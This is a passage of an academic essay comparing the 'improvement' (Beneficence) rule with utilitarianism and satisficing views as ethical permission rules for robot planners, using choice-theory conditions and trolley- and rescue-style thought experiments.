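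Utilitarianism satisfies the Chernoff condition, because if b is the best plan in {a, b, c}, it is also the best in {b, c}. But it lacks Independence, because a is the best plan in {a} but not in {a, b}. Limarga and colleagues illustrate this by noting that the richest person in Timbuktu need not be the richest in the world. They compare "Hedonism" to the fact that someone who isn't the poorest person in Timbuktu isn't the poorest in the world either. This comparison works in only one direction, since someone who isn't the poorest person in the world may still be the poorest in Timbuktu. Owning more than $1,000 is a better comparison, because whether someone owns that much doesn't depend on who else we count.

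Independence is equivalent to the Chernoff condition plus the reverse condition, which says that EP still permits a plan after other plans are added to the menu. Independence implies both. For the converse, suppose EP permits π in Π, and π is also in Π′. EP still permits π in Π ∪ Π′, because this menu only adds plans to Π. Removing every plan that isn't in Π′ then leaves Π′, where EP still permits π by the Chernoff condition.

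*Arrow's condition* lies between Chernoff and Independence:

If Π′ ⊆ Π and |EP(Π) ∩ Π′| ≥ 1, then EP(Π′) = EP(Π) ∩ Π′.

Under Arrow's condition, if at least one permitted plan remains when a menu shrinks, EP permits exactly the remaining plans that it permitted before. This implies Chernoff's condition, which holds trivially when no permitted plan remains. Every rule based on a fixed list satisfies Arrow's condition. Utilitarianism also satisfies it but violates Independence, so Arrow's condition doesn't imply Independence.

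Arrow's condition excludes some rules that the Chernoff condition allows. One such rule permits any plan at most 8 points worse than the best one available. From {a, b, c} it permits a and b. From {a, c} it permits both a and c, because c is exactly 8 points worse than a. Removing b therefore makes c permissible, which Arrow's condition forbids because a was already permissible and is still available.

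| Rule | Chernoff | Arrow | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at most 8 worse than the best | yes | no | no |
| The best plans (utilitarianism) | yes | yes | no |
| The best plans, if they beat the baseline | yes | yes | no |
| The three harm principles | yes | yes | no |
| Improvement rule | yes | yes | yes |

The harm principles do not satisfy Independence because they permit any harm that every plan in the menu shares. If the robot in the burning building can only fight the fire first, the employees' injuries are unavoidable, and No New Harm permits that plan. Adding the option to evacuate the employees first makes the injuries avoidable, so No New Harm then forbids the same plan.

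Several of these conditions are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Limarga and colleagues use the name for Arrow's condition on choice, which *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) traces to a 1959 paper by Kenneth Arrow. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) uses it for Chernoff's condition. Arrow's theorem about voting uses another condition with the same name, under which a group's verdict on two candidates may depend only on how each voter ranks those two. That condition concerns changes in the voters' opinions, not changes in the menu, and Holliday and Pacuit repeat an earlier warning against confusing it with Chernoff's.

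### The best plan, if it beats the baseline

Beneficence and Maximal Welfare are compatible. A rule that satisfies both may permit a plan only if it is the best in the menu and better than the baseline. The most permissive such rule permits every plan that meets both requirements. It permits a from {a}, b from any menu that contains b, and nothing from {c}.

Conditional Non-emptiness and Aggregationism single out this version. If the best plan in a menu is better than the baseline, EP must permit something, and Maximal Welfare allows only a best plan. Aggregationism then requires EP to permit any other plan that ties with it. The resulting rule violates Independence, since it permits a in {a} but forbids a in {a, b} because b is better.

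Economists have studied similar behaviour in consumers. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2018) models three reasons people put off a choice: they can't decide between the options, they find the options unattractive, or there are too many to consider. The second is closest to our case. A shopper who leaves without a coat because even the best one isn't worth its price follows the rule "the best, if it beats the baseline". In all three models, people who do choose always take an option they most prefer.

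The rule also shows that the properties Limarga and colleagues use to distinguish utilitarianism do not single it out. "The best, if it beats the baseline" satisfies all three, Consequential Equivalence, Maximal Welfare and Aggregationism, but not Non-emptiness. Replacing Consequential Equivalence with Non-emptiness does single out utilitarianism, because EP must then permit at least one plan, may permit only best plans, and must permit every plan that ties for best.

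That argument assumes every menu has a best plan. If a robot could always add one more useful action to its plan, the menu would be infinite and no plan would be best. Utilitarianism would then permit nothing either.

Utilitarianism violates Beneficence exactly in menus whose best plan is no better than the baseline. Every plan it permits is as good as the best plan in the menu. If the best plan is better than the baseline, so is every permitted plan. If it isn't, utilitarianism still permits at least one plan, and that plan violates Beneficence. In the example, this happens in only one of the seven menus, {c}.

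When some available plan would leave the world better, a utilitarian designer can therefore add Beneficence without changing which plans are acceptable. The planner still has to search for the best plan, though. The improvement rule avoids this search by giving up Maximal Welfare.

No rule can satisfy Independence, Maximal Welfare and Non-emptiness together. For any two plans a and b where b is better, Non-emptiness requires EP to permit a in {a}, and Independence then requires EP to permit a in {a, b} as well. But Maximal Welfare forbids a in {a, b} because b is better.

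Replacing Non-emptiness with Conditional Non-emptiness doesn't help, because a is an improvement. Without either non-emptiness condition, Independence and Maximal Welfare are consistent, but only a very restrictive rule satisfies both. Every plan on the fixed list must be at least as good as any other plan that could appear with it in a menu, so the list can contain only b. The rule would then forbid a even if a were the only plan available. Almost any designer will therefore have to choose between judging a plan on its own and comparing it with its alternatives.

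### Menus in which nothing passes

Beneficence also contradicts Non-emptiness. In the menu {c}, Non-emptiness requires EP to permit c, but Beneficence forbids it because c is worse than the baseline. The two conditions conflict whenever a menu contains no improvement on the baseline.

Adding the null plan to the menu isn't enough to remove the conflict. In {∅, c}, doing nothing is the better option, but Beneficence forbids it as well. A designer who wants to satisfy Non-emptiness has to add the null plan to every menu and also weaken the requirement from "better than the baseline" to "at least as good". Utilitarianism would satisfy this weaker requirement too, since its best plan could never be worse than doing nothing. (Whether a system should do nothing when no plan passes is a separate moral question.)

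Bossert and Sprumont's *Non-Deteriorating Choice* (2001) studies a requirement of this weaker kind. In their model, every menu contains a reference option, such as the status quo, and the agent always chooses something. A choice is *non-deteriorating* if the chosen option is at least as good as the reference. They present this as an alternative to the usual assumption in economics that people choose what they most prefer, an assumption that experiments often contradict.

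Limarga and colleagues explain Non-emptiness by saying that some alternatives are better than others even when all are terrible. They concede that the condition may be less compelling for ethical permission than for choice. Their name for it, "Consistency Preservation", makes sense in Lindström's paper, which is about drawing plausible conclusions from incomplete information. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, for example, we conclude that Tweety can fly, but we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. In Lindström's system, a selection function picks the most plausible states of the world, and a conclusion follows if it holds in all of them. If the function picked no states, every statement would follow, along with its negation. No such contradiction arises when no plan is permitted, so this reason for Non-emptiness doesn't carry over to ethics.

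However, many theorems about choice assume Non-emptiness and can fail without it. The *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a standard test of consistency in economics, roughly requires that someone who chooses x when y is available never choose y without x when both are available. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* explains that the axiom implies Chernoff's condition only if the agent always chooses something. For example, an agent who picks x from a large menu, but nothing from a smaller menu that also contains x, satisfies the weak axiom and violates Chernoff's condition.

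As another example, Limarga and colleagues find that all three harm principles lack a property called Aizerman, under which removing only forbidden plans from a menu never makes another plan permissible. The improvement rule has this property. Lindström proves that any rule with Non-emptiness and Arrow's condition has it too. The harm principles satisfy Arrow's condition, so they can fail Aizerman only in menus from which they permit nothing. Suppose the robot can either evacuate the employees and let the building burn, or put out the fire while they get hurt. If injuries and the fire both count as harms, Harm Avoidance forbids both plans, because each involves a harm that the other avoids. If the robot then loses its fire extinguisher, the fire becomes unavoidable and evacuation becomes permissible.

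A theorem in Hammond (1992), *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, shows how much Non-emptiness can contribute. Hammond considers ethical norms for decision trees, in which an agent makes several choices in sequence and chance may intervene between them. A norm recommends at least one option at every choice. Hammond requires the norm to cover every finite tree, to depend only on the available consequences, and to recommend the same options at a choice whether or not we include the earlier part of the tree. He proves that such a norm always picks the available consequences that rank highest in a single ordering.

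This result does not apply to beneficence, because beneficence permits no plan when a menu contains no improvement. Suppose a designer amends the rule to permit every plan in such menus. Hammond's result then applies, with a ranking that has only two levels, improvements and everything else. Under uncertainty, however, Hammond's conditions would require the amended rule to maximise the probability of an improvement. It would select a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20 over an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 with no risk of loss.

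### Recovering a measure of goodness from the verdicts

Limarga and colleagues acknowledge that they have no *representation result*, which would show that the rules satisfying certain conditions are exactly those of a certain form, so they describe their properties as salient or distinguishing, not as characteristic. The results above that single out a rule are small representation results, but they all take the measure of goodness as given. A more ambitious result would start from a machine's verdicts and determine whether any measure of goodness fits them.

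Lindström states a theorem for rules that always permit something. If such a rule satisfies Arrow's condition, there is a ranking of the options such that the rule always selects the highest-ranked of those available. The theorem doesn't apply to the improvement rule, which sometimes permits nothing and so violates Non-emptiness. A more general theorem in the same paper does apply, but the relation it produces can't be an ordinary ranking by goodness. The rule rejects c even when c is the only option, so the relation has to make c better than itself.

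*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) takes a more flexible approach. It shows that we can represent any moral theory in a very large class by specifying which properties of the options matter in each context and how they matter. For the improvement rule, the only property needed in any context would presumably be whether a plan is better than the baseline.

Beneficence alone constrains verdicts from a single starting situation very little if we don't know g. Suppose a machine never permits a plan that ends in the same state as doing nothing. We can then give a score of 1 to every state in which a permitted plan ends, and 0 to all others. With these scores, every permitted plan, however destructive, counts as an improvement over doing nothing.

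We learn more by comparing verdicts from different starting situations. Bossert and Sprumont prove that an agent's choices are non-deteriorating under some ranking without ties exactly when those choices never form a cycle. For example, no such ranking fits an agent who gives up x for y when x is the status quo and gives up y for x when y is. The same is true of longer cycles. Bossert and Sprumont exclude ties because a ranking on which everything tied would fit any behaviour.

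A similar result holds for Beneficence as Limarga and colleagues define it, with the starting state as the baseline. If a robot stacks the chairs in a hall whenever they are spread out, and spreads them out whenever they are stacked, Beneficence would require each arrangement to be better than the other, which is impossible on any measure of goodness. In general, if there are finitely many states, some measure makes every permitted plan an improvement exactly when no chain of permitted plans leads back to its starting state.

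If permitted plans form a loop, goodness can't rise with every plan, because it must return to its original value. If there are no loops, we can score each state by the number of plans in the longest permitted chain that ends there. A permitted plan extends the longest chain ending at its starting state by one plan, so it leads to a state with a higher score.

An auditor could therefore look for loops in a machine's permissions without knowing what it was designed to value. A loop would show that the machine violates this version of Beneficence under every measure of goodness. But the auditor would have to describe the states in enough detail. For example, a caretaker who stacks a hall's chairs for cleaning and spreads them out for a concert may be improving things each time. The apparent loop disappears once the description includes what the hall is needed for.

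## When a better plan was available

The improvement rule permits a plan that makes the world slightly better even when the agent could just as easily have made it much better. Many people find this too lenient. Their complaint counts against the claim that improvement is sufficient to make a plan acceptable, not against Beneficence.

### The same effort for less good

Jamieson and Elliot first raise the problem as an objection to satisficing. Suppose an agent can deliver a benefit of N or N+1, with the same sacrifice and the same certainty. They can't see how she could be right to choose the smaller benefit with a clear mind. The case differs from ones in which doing more would require more sacrifice. Someone who builds houses for charity six nights a week and watches television on the seventh seems to do nothing wrong, but she would have to work another night to do more.

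The case is also a problem for their own principle, because both benefits improve the world. Their remedy is the *efficiency condition*, which requires the best result that a person's chosen effort allows. If e(π) is the effort that plan π takes, we can write the condition as:

If π ∈ EP(Π), π′ ∈ Π and e(π′) ≤ e(π), then g(π′) ≤ g(π).

A plan is permitted only if no other plan in the menu does more good for the same effort or less. When Jamieson and Elliot sum up the condition, they mention only alternatives that take the *same* effort. Suppose one fundraising scheme takes an afternoon and raises $500 for a hospital, while another takes three afternoons and raises $200. If no other plan takes exactly three afternoons, the second scheme passes their version but fails the one above, because the first scheme raises more for less effort.

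The condition doesn't specify how much effort people must make. If all the plans in a menu take equal effort, it permits only the best, as Maximal Welfare does, but it excludes nothing if every better plan takes more effort. Someone who gives one dollar to the best available charity can satisfy it as fully as someone who gives away a fortune. Jamieson and Elliot set aside the questions of what counts as effort and how required effort relates to the effort people are willing to make.

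With the efficiency condition added, the improvement rule no longer satisfies Independence, because whether a plan is permitted depends on which other plans are available. If two plans take the same effort, the amended rule permits the less beneficial one when it is the only plan available but forbids it when the other is available too.

### One child or two

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton described a case in which this dependence on the available options seems right. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, or you can let the building crush your arms and save either one child or both. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so large. But it seems wrong to save only one child, because saving both would require no greater sacrifice.

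Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains the two judgements together. You have a prerogative to keep your arms, and your interest in keeping them is the only one that could justify leaving a child to die. Once you give up your arms, you have no justification for not saving the second child.

Suppose that g assigns a value of 10 to each child's life and 4 to your arms, and that losing your arms is part of the effort a rescue takes.

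| Option | Change in goodness | Common judgement | Improvement rule | Improvement rule with efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save nobody | 0 | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Save one child | +6 | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Save both children | +16 | permitted | permitted | permitted |

The improvement rule conflicts with common judgement about saving nobody and about saving one child. Adding the efficiency condition resolves the conflict about saving one child, but leaves saving both as the only permitted option. A principle that Jamieson and Elliot designed to be less demanding than utilitarianism would therefore require you to give up your arms. You could avoid this if you also had the option of making some small, easy improvement, such as comforting a bystander. The conflict about saving nobody comes from Beneficence itself, and depends on the moral standing of inaction.

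The common judgements also raise a puzzle. If saving nobody is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save nobody rather than save only one. But suppose you dislike one of the children and won't save both. By this reasoning, you should save neither, which is hard to believe.

Horton's solution depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to give up your arms for one child, you can't cite their loss as a reason not to save both. You therefore ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to save one. Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) raises two difficulties. First, on this view nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever does more than duty requires, because anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to make it. Second, if two people both keep their arms, only the one who was willing to lose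 them has acted wrongly, and it seems odd that the less generous person should have the less demanding duty.

Pummer accepts both common judgements but rejects the inference from them. He imagines that pressing one button saves a hundred children, while pressing another saves the same hundred and also prevents a further child from losing a foot. Either button drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you die in agony. Doing nothing seems permissible, but pressing the first button seems wrong because you could have saved the foot as well without sacrificing anything more. But it would be absurd to tell someone who isn't going to press the second button that she must let a hundred children die. Pummer concludes that, given that she won't do the best thing, she has a *conditional permission* to do the next best thing or nothing.

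A permissibility function can't express this, because it returns a single set of plans for the whole menu. A designer might try to work out the conditional verdict by deleting the best plan and applying the function again to what remains. But Pummer warns against treating an option that someone has ruled out as if it were unavailable. Suppose you can do nothing, give up both arms to save a child's left arm, or give up both arms to save that left arm and another child's life. If the third option didn't exist, the second might be an acceptable, if extravagant, act of kindness. When it does exist and you refuse it, choosing the second is arguably disrespectful to the child you leave to die. Deleting the third option from the menu would conceal this. (Beneficence forbids the second option anyway if all arms count equally, because you lose two to save one.)

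### Preventing good for no reason

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley objects that satisficing rules permit people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose the value of the world will rise by 100 if you stay on your couch, but by only 20 if you get up. A rule that accepts any gain of at least 20 permits you to get up, even if doing so doesn't benefit you.

Whether the improvement rule also permits this depends on the baseline. If we set the value of the world before you act at 0, the verdicts are:

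| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Value if you get up | Getting up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world before the act | 0 | 20 | permitted |
| The world if you do nothing | 100 | 20 | forbidden |

On either baseline, the efficiency condition forbids getting up, because staying on the couch does more good for less effort. The version that covers only alternatives requiring the same effort might not forbid it, since staying on the couch takes less effort than getting up.

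Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, distinguishes preventing a good from precluding it. If you choose the less enjoyable of two films, you preclude the pleasure of the better one but don't prevent it, because that pleasure wasn't already going to occur. Rogers doesn't think the distinction makes a serious difference to his argument, but it matters for Beneficence. If the baseline is doing nothing, a permitted plan can't leave the world with less good than doing nothing would, but it can still preclude any amount of good that another plan would have brought about.

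In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, Slater retells Tim Mulgan's example of a runaway trolley heading for a cliff with ten people on board. An agent can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander, Bob, so that he falls onto the track. Shooting Bob leaves nine more people alive than doing nothing would, so the improvement rule permits it, even though the sandbag would have saved everyone.

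Slater thinks verdicts like this are a worse problem for satisficing than the case of the surgeon who kills one patient to save five is for utilitarianism. A utilitarian can at least reply that the surgeon brings about the best available outcome, but shooting Bob isn't the best option by the satisficer's own measure. The efficiency condition forbids shooting Bob as long as pushing the sandbag is no harder.

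### Good plans with bad steps

When a plan is compared with doing nothing, rescuing a vase can make up for needlessly smashing a cup. The needless damage can also be much larger. Suppose someone carries a hundred paintings out of a museum that is about to flood and then slashes eighty of them. If each painting is worth 1, her plan still passes, because it leaves the world better by 20 than doing nothing would have.

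The slashing would fail the condition as a separate plan, so an agent who wants permission to do damage has a reason to bundle that damage with a good deed.

Comparing each step with stopping just before it would rule out the slashing, but also surgery, because the first cut does harm. A more discriminating test asks whether the plan would be better with some of its steps left out:

If π ∈ EP(Π) and leaving out some steps of π gives an executable plan σ, then g(σ) ≤ g(π).

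The museum plan fails because carrying the paintings out without slashing any would save all hundred. Surgery passes because leaving out the repair would make the patient worse off, leaving out the cut would make the repair impossible, and leaving out both would mean that he never gets better.

To find the pointless steps in a plan, we have to try leaving out combinations of steps as well as single ones. Suppose a doctor saves a choking patient, then cuts open a healthy one for no reason and stitches him up, leaving a scar. Without the stitching, the healthy patient would be much worse off, and without the cut, there would be nothing to stitch. Only leaving out both steps shows that they were pointless. A plan with ten steps has 1,023 shorter versions, including the null plan, so a full check can take a lot of work.

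This test preserves Independence if it covers every executable shorter version of the plan, whether or not that version is on the menu. The verdict then depends only on the plan and the model of the world. But if the modeller has defined "rescue the paintings and slash eighty" as a single action, there is no step to leave out. The test also can't detect that a different action would have been better. Shooting Bob passes, for example, because ten people die if that step is left out.

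For people, it can also be unclear whether the shorter plan is possible. In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell imagines someone who is struggling not to pop a child's bubble when a fundraiser asks her for a last-minute donation to an extremely effective project. She can bring herself to donate only if she stops resisting the urge. Chappell accepts that popping the bubble and donating is then permissible, because giving in is necessary for the greater good. If we considered only her physical abilities, donating without popping the bubble would look possible, so popping it would look needless.

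### How much effort to require

The efficiency condition governs how people use their effort, but it doesn't set a minimum. Several philosophers have tried to add one without again demanding the best.

Rogers proposes that what an agent must do depends on how good things were before the act, what the alternatives would achieve and what the agent would have to give up for them. On this view, the agent must bring about a better result if the improvement is appreciable and requires no significant sacrifice. In one of his examples, Trent is relaxing on a bench and could walk to a snack stand for a candy bar, which he would enjoy a little. Rogers thinks the gain is too small, given the exertion, to make staying on the bench wrong.

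Mulgan objects that views of this kind aren't consequentialist, because they define an agent's obligations partly by what the agent would have to sacrifice. Rogers replies that the agent's sacrifice is itself an outcome of the act. He concedes that he has no precise method for deciding which sacrifices are significant, and that these judgements will be largely intuitive.

Chappell prefers a simpler structure, with a limit on the willpower that morality can demand. If w(A) is the willpower that act A takes and X is the limit, or *effort ceiling*, then A is permissible if and only if:

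g(A) ≥ g(B) for every available act B with w(B) ≤ max(X, w(A)).

People must therefore do at least as much good as they could with X willpower. If they choose to use more than that, they must do the most good they can with the amount they use. In Horton's case, if giving up your arms takes more willpower than X, the rule matches common judgement about all three options. It also requires you to stay on the couch.

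Chappell's rule resembles Beneficence. When doing nothing takes no more willpower than X, every act the rule permits is at least as good as doing nothing. But the rule allows ties, so doing nothing can be permissible.

Chappell measures effort by willpower rather than by loss of welfare because the two can differ. For example, one person might have to decide to give a large part of his savings to charity. Another might have set up the same transfer while sleepwalking, become more comfortable with the idea because of a dream, and now only have to leave the transfer alone. Both would lose the same amount of money, but giving is harder for the first. Regular exercise can also be hard for a lazy person even though it benefits him.

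Chappell uses a separate theory of blame to set the ceiling, X, at the effort a particular person needs to act with adequate concern for others. Selfish people need more effort to do this, so their ceiling is higher and they can't excuse themselves by saying that they find kindness difficult.

Chappell thinks the most serious objection concerns personal projects. Training for a marathon takes willpower that a runner could probably use to do more good, so the rule seems to forbid it. Chappell replies that giving up marathon training might be the first step towards giving up all personal projects, which would take far more willpower than giving up just one. He calls this reply promising but not decisive.

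Slater objects that the rule is still too permissive. Suppose that in Horton's case the second child has a cold, which you would catch if you saved both. Saving both is now slightly harder than saving only one, so saving only one does the most good possible at its level of effort. Chappell's rule therefore permits saving only one, and the efficiency condition doesn't rule it out either. Many such cases arise if the best option is made a little harder than a much worse one. If pushing the sandbag is slightly harder than shooting Bob, and both take more than X effort, the rule permits murdering Bob.

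One possible repair is to compare each act with others that take roughly the same effort. Slater considers a donor for whom any amount from £50 to £99 feels about the same, but £100 feels like a bigger step. Giving £50 saves one child, giving £100 saves two, and each pound in between adds a small benefit, such as toys for the first child. If the donor makes the comparison only once, the rule may require £99 instead of £50 but not the extra pound that would save another child. If she must repeat the comparison from each new amount, a series of small increases can add up to an enormous demand.

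Another fix would forbid an act only if a similarly difficult alternative does *significantly* more good. If "significantly" means a large share of the total, killing Bob may become acceptable once the trolley carries a thousand people. If it means a fixed amount, such as one life, people who give more than the minimum may have to keep giving for as long as a few more dollars would save someone, while those who give only the minimum would do nothing wrong.

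Slater finds dividing the extra good by the extra effort more promising, but this too can permit murder. Suppose the agent would lose her legs on the way to either the gun or the sandbag, so that doing nothing is permissible. She also hates Bob so much that going to the sandbag would take her vastly more willpower than going to the gun. The extra good per unit of effort is then small, and the rule permits her to shoot him. Using a typical person's effort instead would avoid this result but abandon the idea that demands matter because of how hard they are for the person who faces them.

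Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, argues for a ratio without an effort ceiling, because a ceiling can require too much when the gain is trivial. Suppose you have a spare bouquet that your elderly neighbour would enjoy a little, but the weather is bad and your chair is comfortable. Taking her the flowers would require less effort than any plausible ceiling, so Chappell's rule requires it, but Weber doesn't think you would deserve blame for staying in.

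Weber also thinks a ceiling can require too little. Suppose you are stuck on a railway track and can save your life only by blowing up a train full of people. Letting the train hit you is about as hard as anything could be, yet Weber thinks you must do it. Chappell could reply that X is very high here, because anyone who blew up the train would show too little concern for others. But a ceiling that can rise this far gives people little protection from extreme demands.

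Weber's rule permits an act if no alternative does more good for the same burden or less, and no more burdensome alternative does enough extra good to justify the extra burden. To compare act b with a better but more burdensome act a, it uses the ratio

(goodness(a) − goodness(b)) / (burdens(a) − burdens(b)).

If this ratio reaches a chosen threshold, b is wrong. The table applies the rule to the case of the child with a cold, with a threshold of 1 and an effort ceiling of 10 for Chappell's rule. The scores for good already include the loss of your arms.

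| Option | Burden | Good | Improvement rule with efficiency | Chappell's rule | Weber's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save nobody | 0 | 0 | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Save one child | 1,000 | 100 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Save both and catch a cold | 1,001 | 200 | permitted | permitted | permitted |

Going from saving nobody to saving both gives a ratio of about 0.2, so saving nobody is permissible, but going from saving one to saving both gives a ratio of 100, so saving only one is not. Weber's rule is the only one of the three that matches common judgement here.

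However, the rule sets no limit on how much it can require an agent to sacrifice. If each further donation saves a life and is only slightly harder than the last, the ratio of benefit to burden stays high and the donor must keep giving. The agent who hates Bob also remains a problem, because the rule excuses her if her extra burden is large enough to bring the ratio below the threshold.

### The case for the simple test

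Unlike the improvement rule, the efficiency condition requires a planner to survey alternatives, at least those that take no more effort. Finding one better plan that is equally easy is enough to show that the original is inefficient, but a planner that stops searching early can't conclude that its plan is efficient. The planner also needs a measure of effort, and Slater notes that people find it hard to compare how much willpower two acts require, even for themselves.

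These are good reasons to use the simple test, but, as Jamieson and Elliot say about satisficing, a good rule of thumb need not explain what makes an action right. The reasons can satisfy a designer who wants a workable filter, but they don't show that improving the world is sufficient to make a plan right.

That argument could be that people should have some freedom in how they do good. Jamieson and Elliot expect their view to permit a wide range of actions in most cases, because there are many ways to improve the world. They acknowledge that some readers will find the view too vague as a guide, but they think it spares people many of the painful trade-offs that utilitarians face. The efficiency condition removes much of this freedom. If you could spend a free afternoon coaching children, planting trees or reading to hospital patients, all with the same effort, it permits only the one that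 does the most good, unless there is a tie.

Slater has used such examples to argue that efficiency can also be too strict. If you take your mother to your favourite restaurant when she would have enjoyed hers slightly more, you seem to do nothing wrong, especially if you didn't have to take her out at all. Under efficiency, it would even be wrong to choose a lemonade from a vending machine if a cola would have made you happier and the choice affected nobody else.

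Defenders of efficiency could reply that acting against a preference takes extra effort. Weber shows why this reply is risky when presenting Slater's objection to Chappell. Suppose someone gives all her savings to a charity that researches the illness her mother spent a career fighting, although another charity would do slightly more good. If her attachment makes the other donation harder, the efficiency condition permits her choice. But then it also permits a rescuer who mildly dislikes one of three people in a burning building to save only the other two, since saving all three would be slightly harder for him. If feelings like these don't count as adding effort, the condition forbids both choices.

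The simple test permits both, and it also permits shooting Bob or saving only one of Horton's two children. A designer could rule out shooting Bob with a separate prohibition on killing, without comparing plans. Ruling out the rescue of only one child is harder, because the same rescue would be heroic if you had no way to save the other. If a rule satisfies Independence, whether it permits saving only one child can't depend on whether you could have saved both.

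## Duties and permissions that depend on who is acting

A measure of goodness such as the number of survivors gives a plan the same score whoever carries it out. But many moral reasons are *agent-relative*, meaning they refer to the person who has them. Your reason not to kill anyone yourself, for example, is different from a reason to reduce the number of killings in the world, and your reason to care for your own child is different from a reason to promote the care of children. Philosophers usually sort the rules based on such reasons into constraints, special duties and options. Beneficence can be combined with a constraint, but it contradicts some special duties and options.

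### Killing one person to stop two killings

A *constraint* forbids an act even when the act would prevent several others of the same kind. Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) describes a case with six agents. If one refuses to harm an innocent person, the other five will each do the same harm to someone equally innocent, and nothing else of moral importance depends on the choice. People who believe in a constraint against such harm think the agent must refuse, at least in some cases of this kind. Absolutists think so however many harms the act would prevent, while others would allow one harm to prevent twenty but not to prevent three.

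This goes further than the case of the surgeon who kills one patient to save five. A designer can forbid the surgeon's plan by counting a killing as six ordinary deaths, so that the plan scores −6 and doing nothing scores −5. But on that measure, killing one person to stop two killings scores −6, and letting them happen scores −12. Giving killings more weight doesn't reverse this ranking, because two killings still count as worse than one.

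Anyone who believes in constraints must deny that improving the world is enough to make a plan acceptable. They can still accept Beneficence, because it never requires EP to permit a plan. A designer can apply Beneficence and a constraint one after the other, and each will only rule out plans.

Not everyone thinks constraints make sense. Even Robert Nozick, who defends them, asks whether it is irrational to think an act so important to avoid and yet refuse to minimise how often it happens. He answers that people are ends and not merely means, so nobody may sacrifice them for other purposes without their consent. Scheffler replies that all six potential victims have this status, and that more of them suffer the violation if the agent refuses to commit it. It doesn't help to say that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to prevent harm, because that is the claim that needs explaining.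 Scheffler grants that constraints have great intuitive appeal, but finds no convincing rationale for them. This gives defenders of the improvement rule some support, though many people are surer that the agent should refuse than they are of any theory that might explain why.

### Promises and children

*Special duties* are duties to particular people, such as one's children, patients, students, or people to whom one has made promises. They conflict with Beneficence less often than one might expect. A father who saves his drowning daughter instead of two strangers does less good than he could have, but much more than if he had stayed on the beach. His choice violates Maximal Welfare but satisfies Beneficence.

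A duty conflicts with Beneficence when it requires something worse than doing nothing. Suppose a father can call a clinic to book its last appointment for his daughter, who would gain 5 from it. If he doesn't call, another child will take the appointment and gain 6. Most people think he may call, and many think he ought to, but Beneficence forbids it because calling lowers the total by 1.

A promise can also require you to do something that makes the world worse. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house. You then find that helping would leave you 5 units worse off and him only 3 units better off, because he could manage almost as well alone. A promise doesn't usually lapse when it becomes inconvenient, but keeping this one would lower your combined well-being by 2 units.

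A designer could respond by counting each broken promise as a loss of 4. Staying at home then scores −4 and helping scores −2, so helping is an improvement. But Hurley (2018), in *New Consequentialism and the New Doing-Allowing Distinction*, points out that we ordinarily think a promise binds even if breaking it would lead two other people to keep theirs. If helping your friend means that two other promises get broken, helping scores −10 and staying at home still scores −4, so Beneficence forbids helping again.

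Scheffler sketches a less strict view of promises. Someone who makes a promise gives up the freedom to put their own interests ahead of the promisee's, but may still break the promise when breaking it is better overall. This view seems close to Beneficence, except that Beneficence would require people to break the promise in such a case, whereas Scheffler would often permit them to keep it.

### Freedom to pursue one's own projects

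*Options* are permissions to do less than the best. Scheffler's version, which he calls an *agent-centred prerogative*, lets people give their own interests extra weight throughout their lives. He rejects giving people half their time off from morality, because this would divide each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, and the egoist would be permitted to do anything.

If M is the weight, an agent may carry out plan P unless some alternative A meets both of these conditions:

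1. A has a better overall outcome than P.
2. The loss to others from P, compared with A, is more than M times the agent's loss from A, compared with P.

Suppose M is 2 and a trumpeter can either practise or sit quietly. Practising benefits her by 3 and harms her neighbours by 4 in total. Sitting quietly is better overall, but she may practise because the neighbours' loss of 4 is less than twice the 3 she would lose by sitting quietly. But Beneficence forbids practising, because it leaves the world worse by 1 than doing nothing.

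Beneficence permits many other options. If the neighbours enjoyed the music, a musician could practise even though she might do far more good at a homeless shelter. Jamieson and Elliot wanted their view to leave people this kind of freedom. Beneficence does rule out making the world worse on balance, and it rules out doing nothing.

Shelly Kagan objects that Scheffler's prerogative permits too much. Most people think you needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if the extra weight you may give your own interests (M) is high enough to let you keep the money, it would also seem to let you kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000. In an essay added to the revised edition of his book, Scheffler replies that the agent's stakes in the two cases usually differ. Killing the uncle would bring fear, shame and the risk of prison, whereas keeping the money brings at most some guilt. For killers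 who feel no such qualms, he considers a ban on harming people unless doing so produces the best available outcome.

Beneficence would provide part of that ban. Killing the uncle makes the world worse than doing nothing, whereas keeping the money leaves the world as it was, so even a weaker test that allowed ties would distinguish the two. But Beneficence would still let someone shoot Bob to stop the trolley when a sandbag would stop it too.

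The table compares ordinary judgements with Beneficence. "Not excluded" means that Beneficence leaves the decision to other rules.

| Plan | Better than doing nothing? | Common judgement | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one person to stop two killings | yes | forbidden | not excluded |
| Save your child instead of two strangers | yes | permitted or required | not excluded |
| Take the last appointment for your daughter | no | permitted or required | forbidden |
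| Keep the promise to help a friend move | no | required | forbidden |
| Practise the trumpet | no | permitted | forbidden |

### When the only alternative is to do nothing

Constraints are consistent with Beneficence, but combining the two can give a strange result. In *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, Schroeder (2007) imagines that Franz can prevent Hans and Jens from committing one murder each by committing a murder himself. Suppose his only other option is to do nothing, and each murder scores −1.

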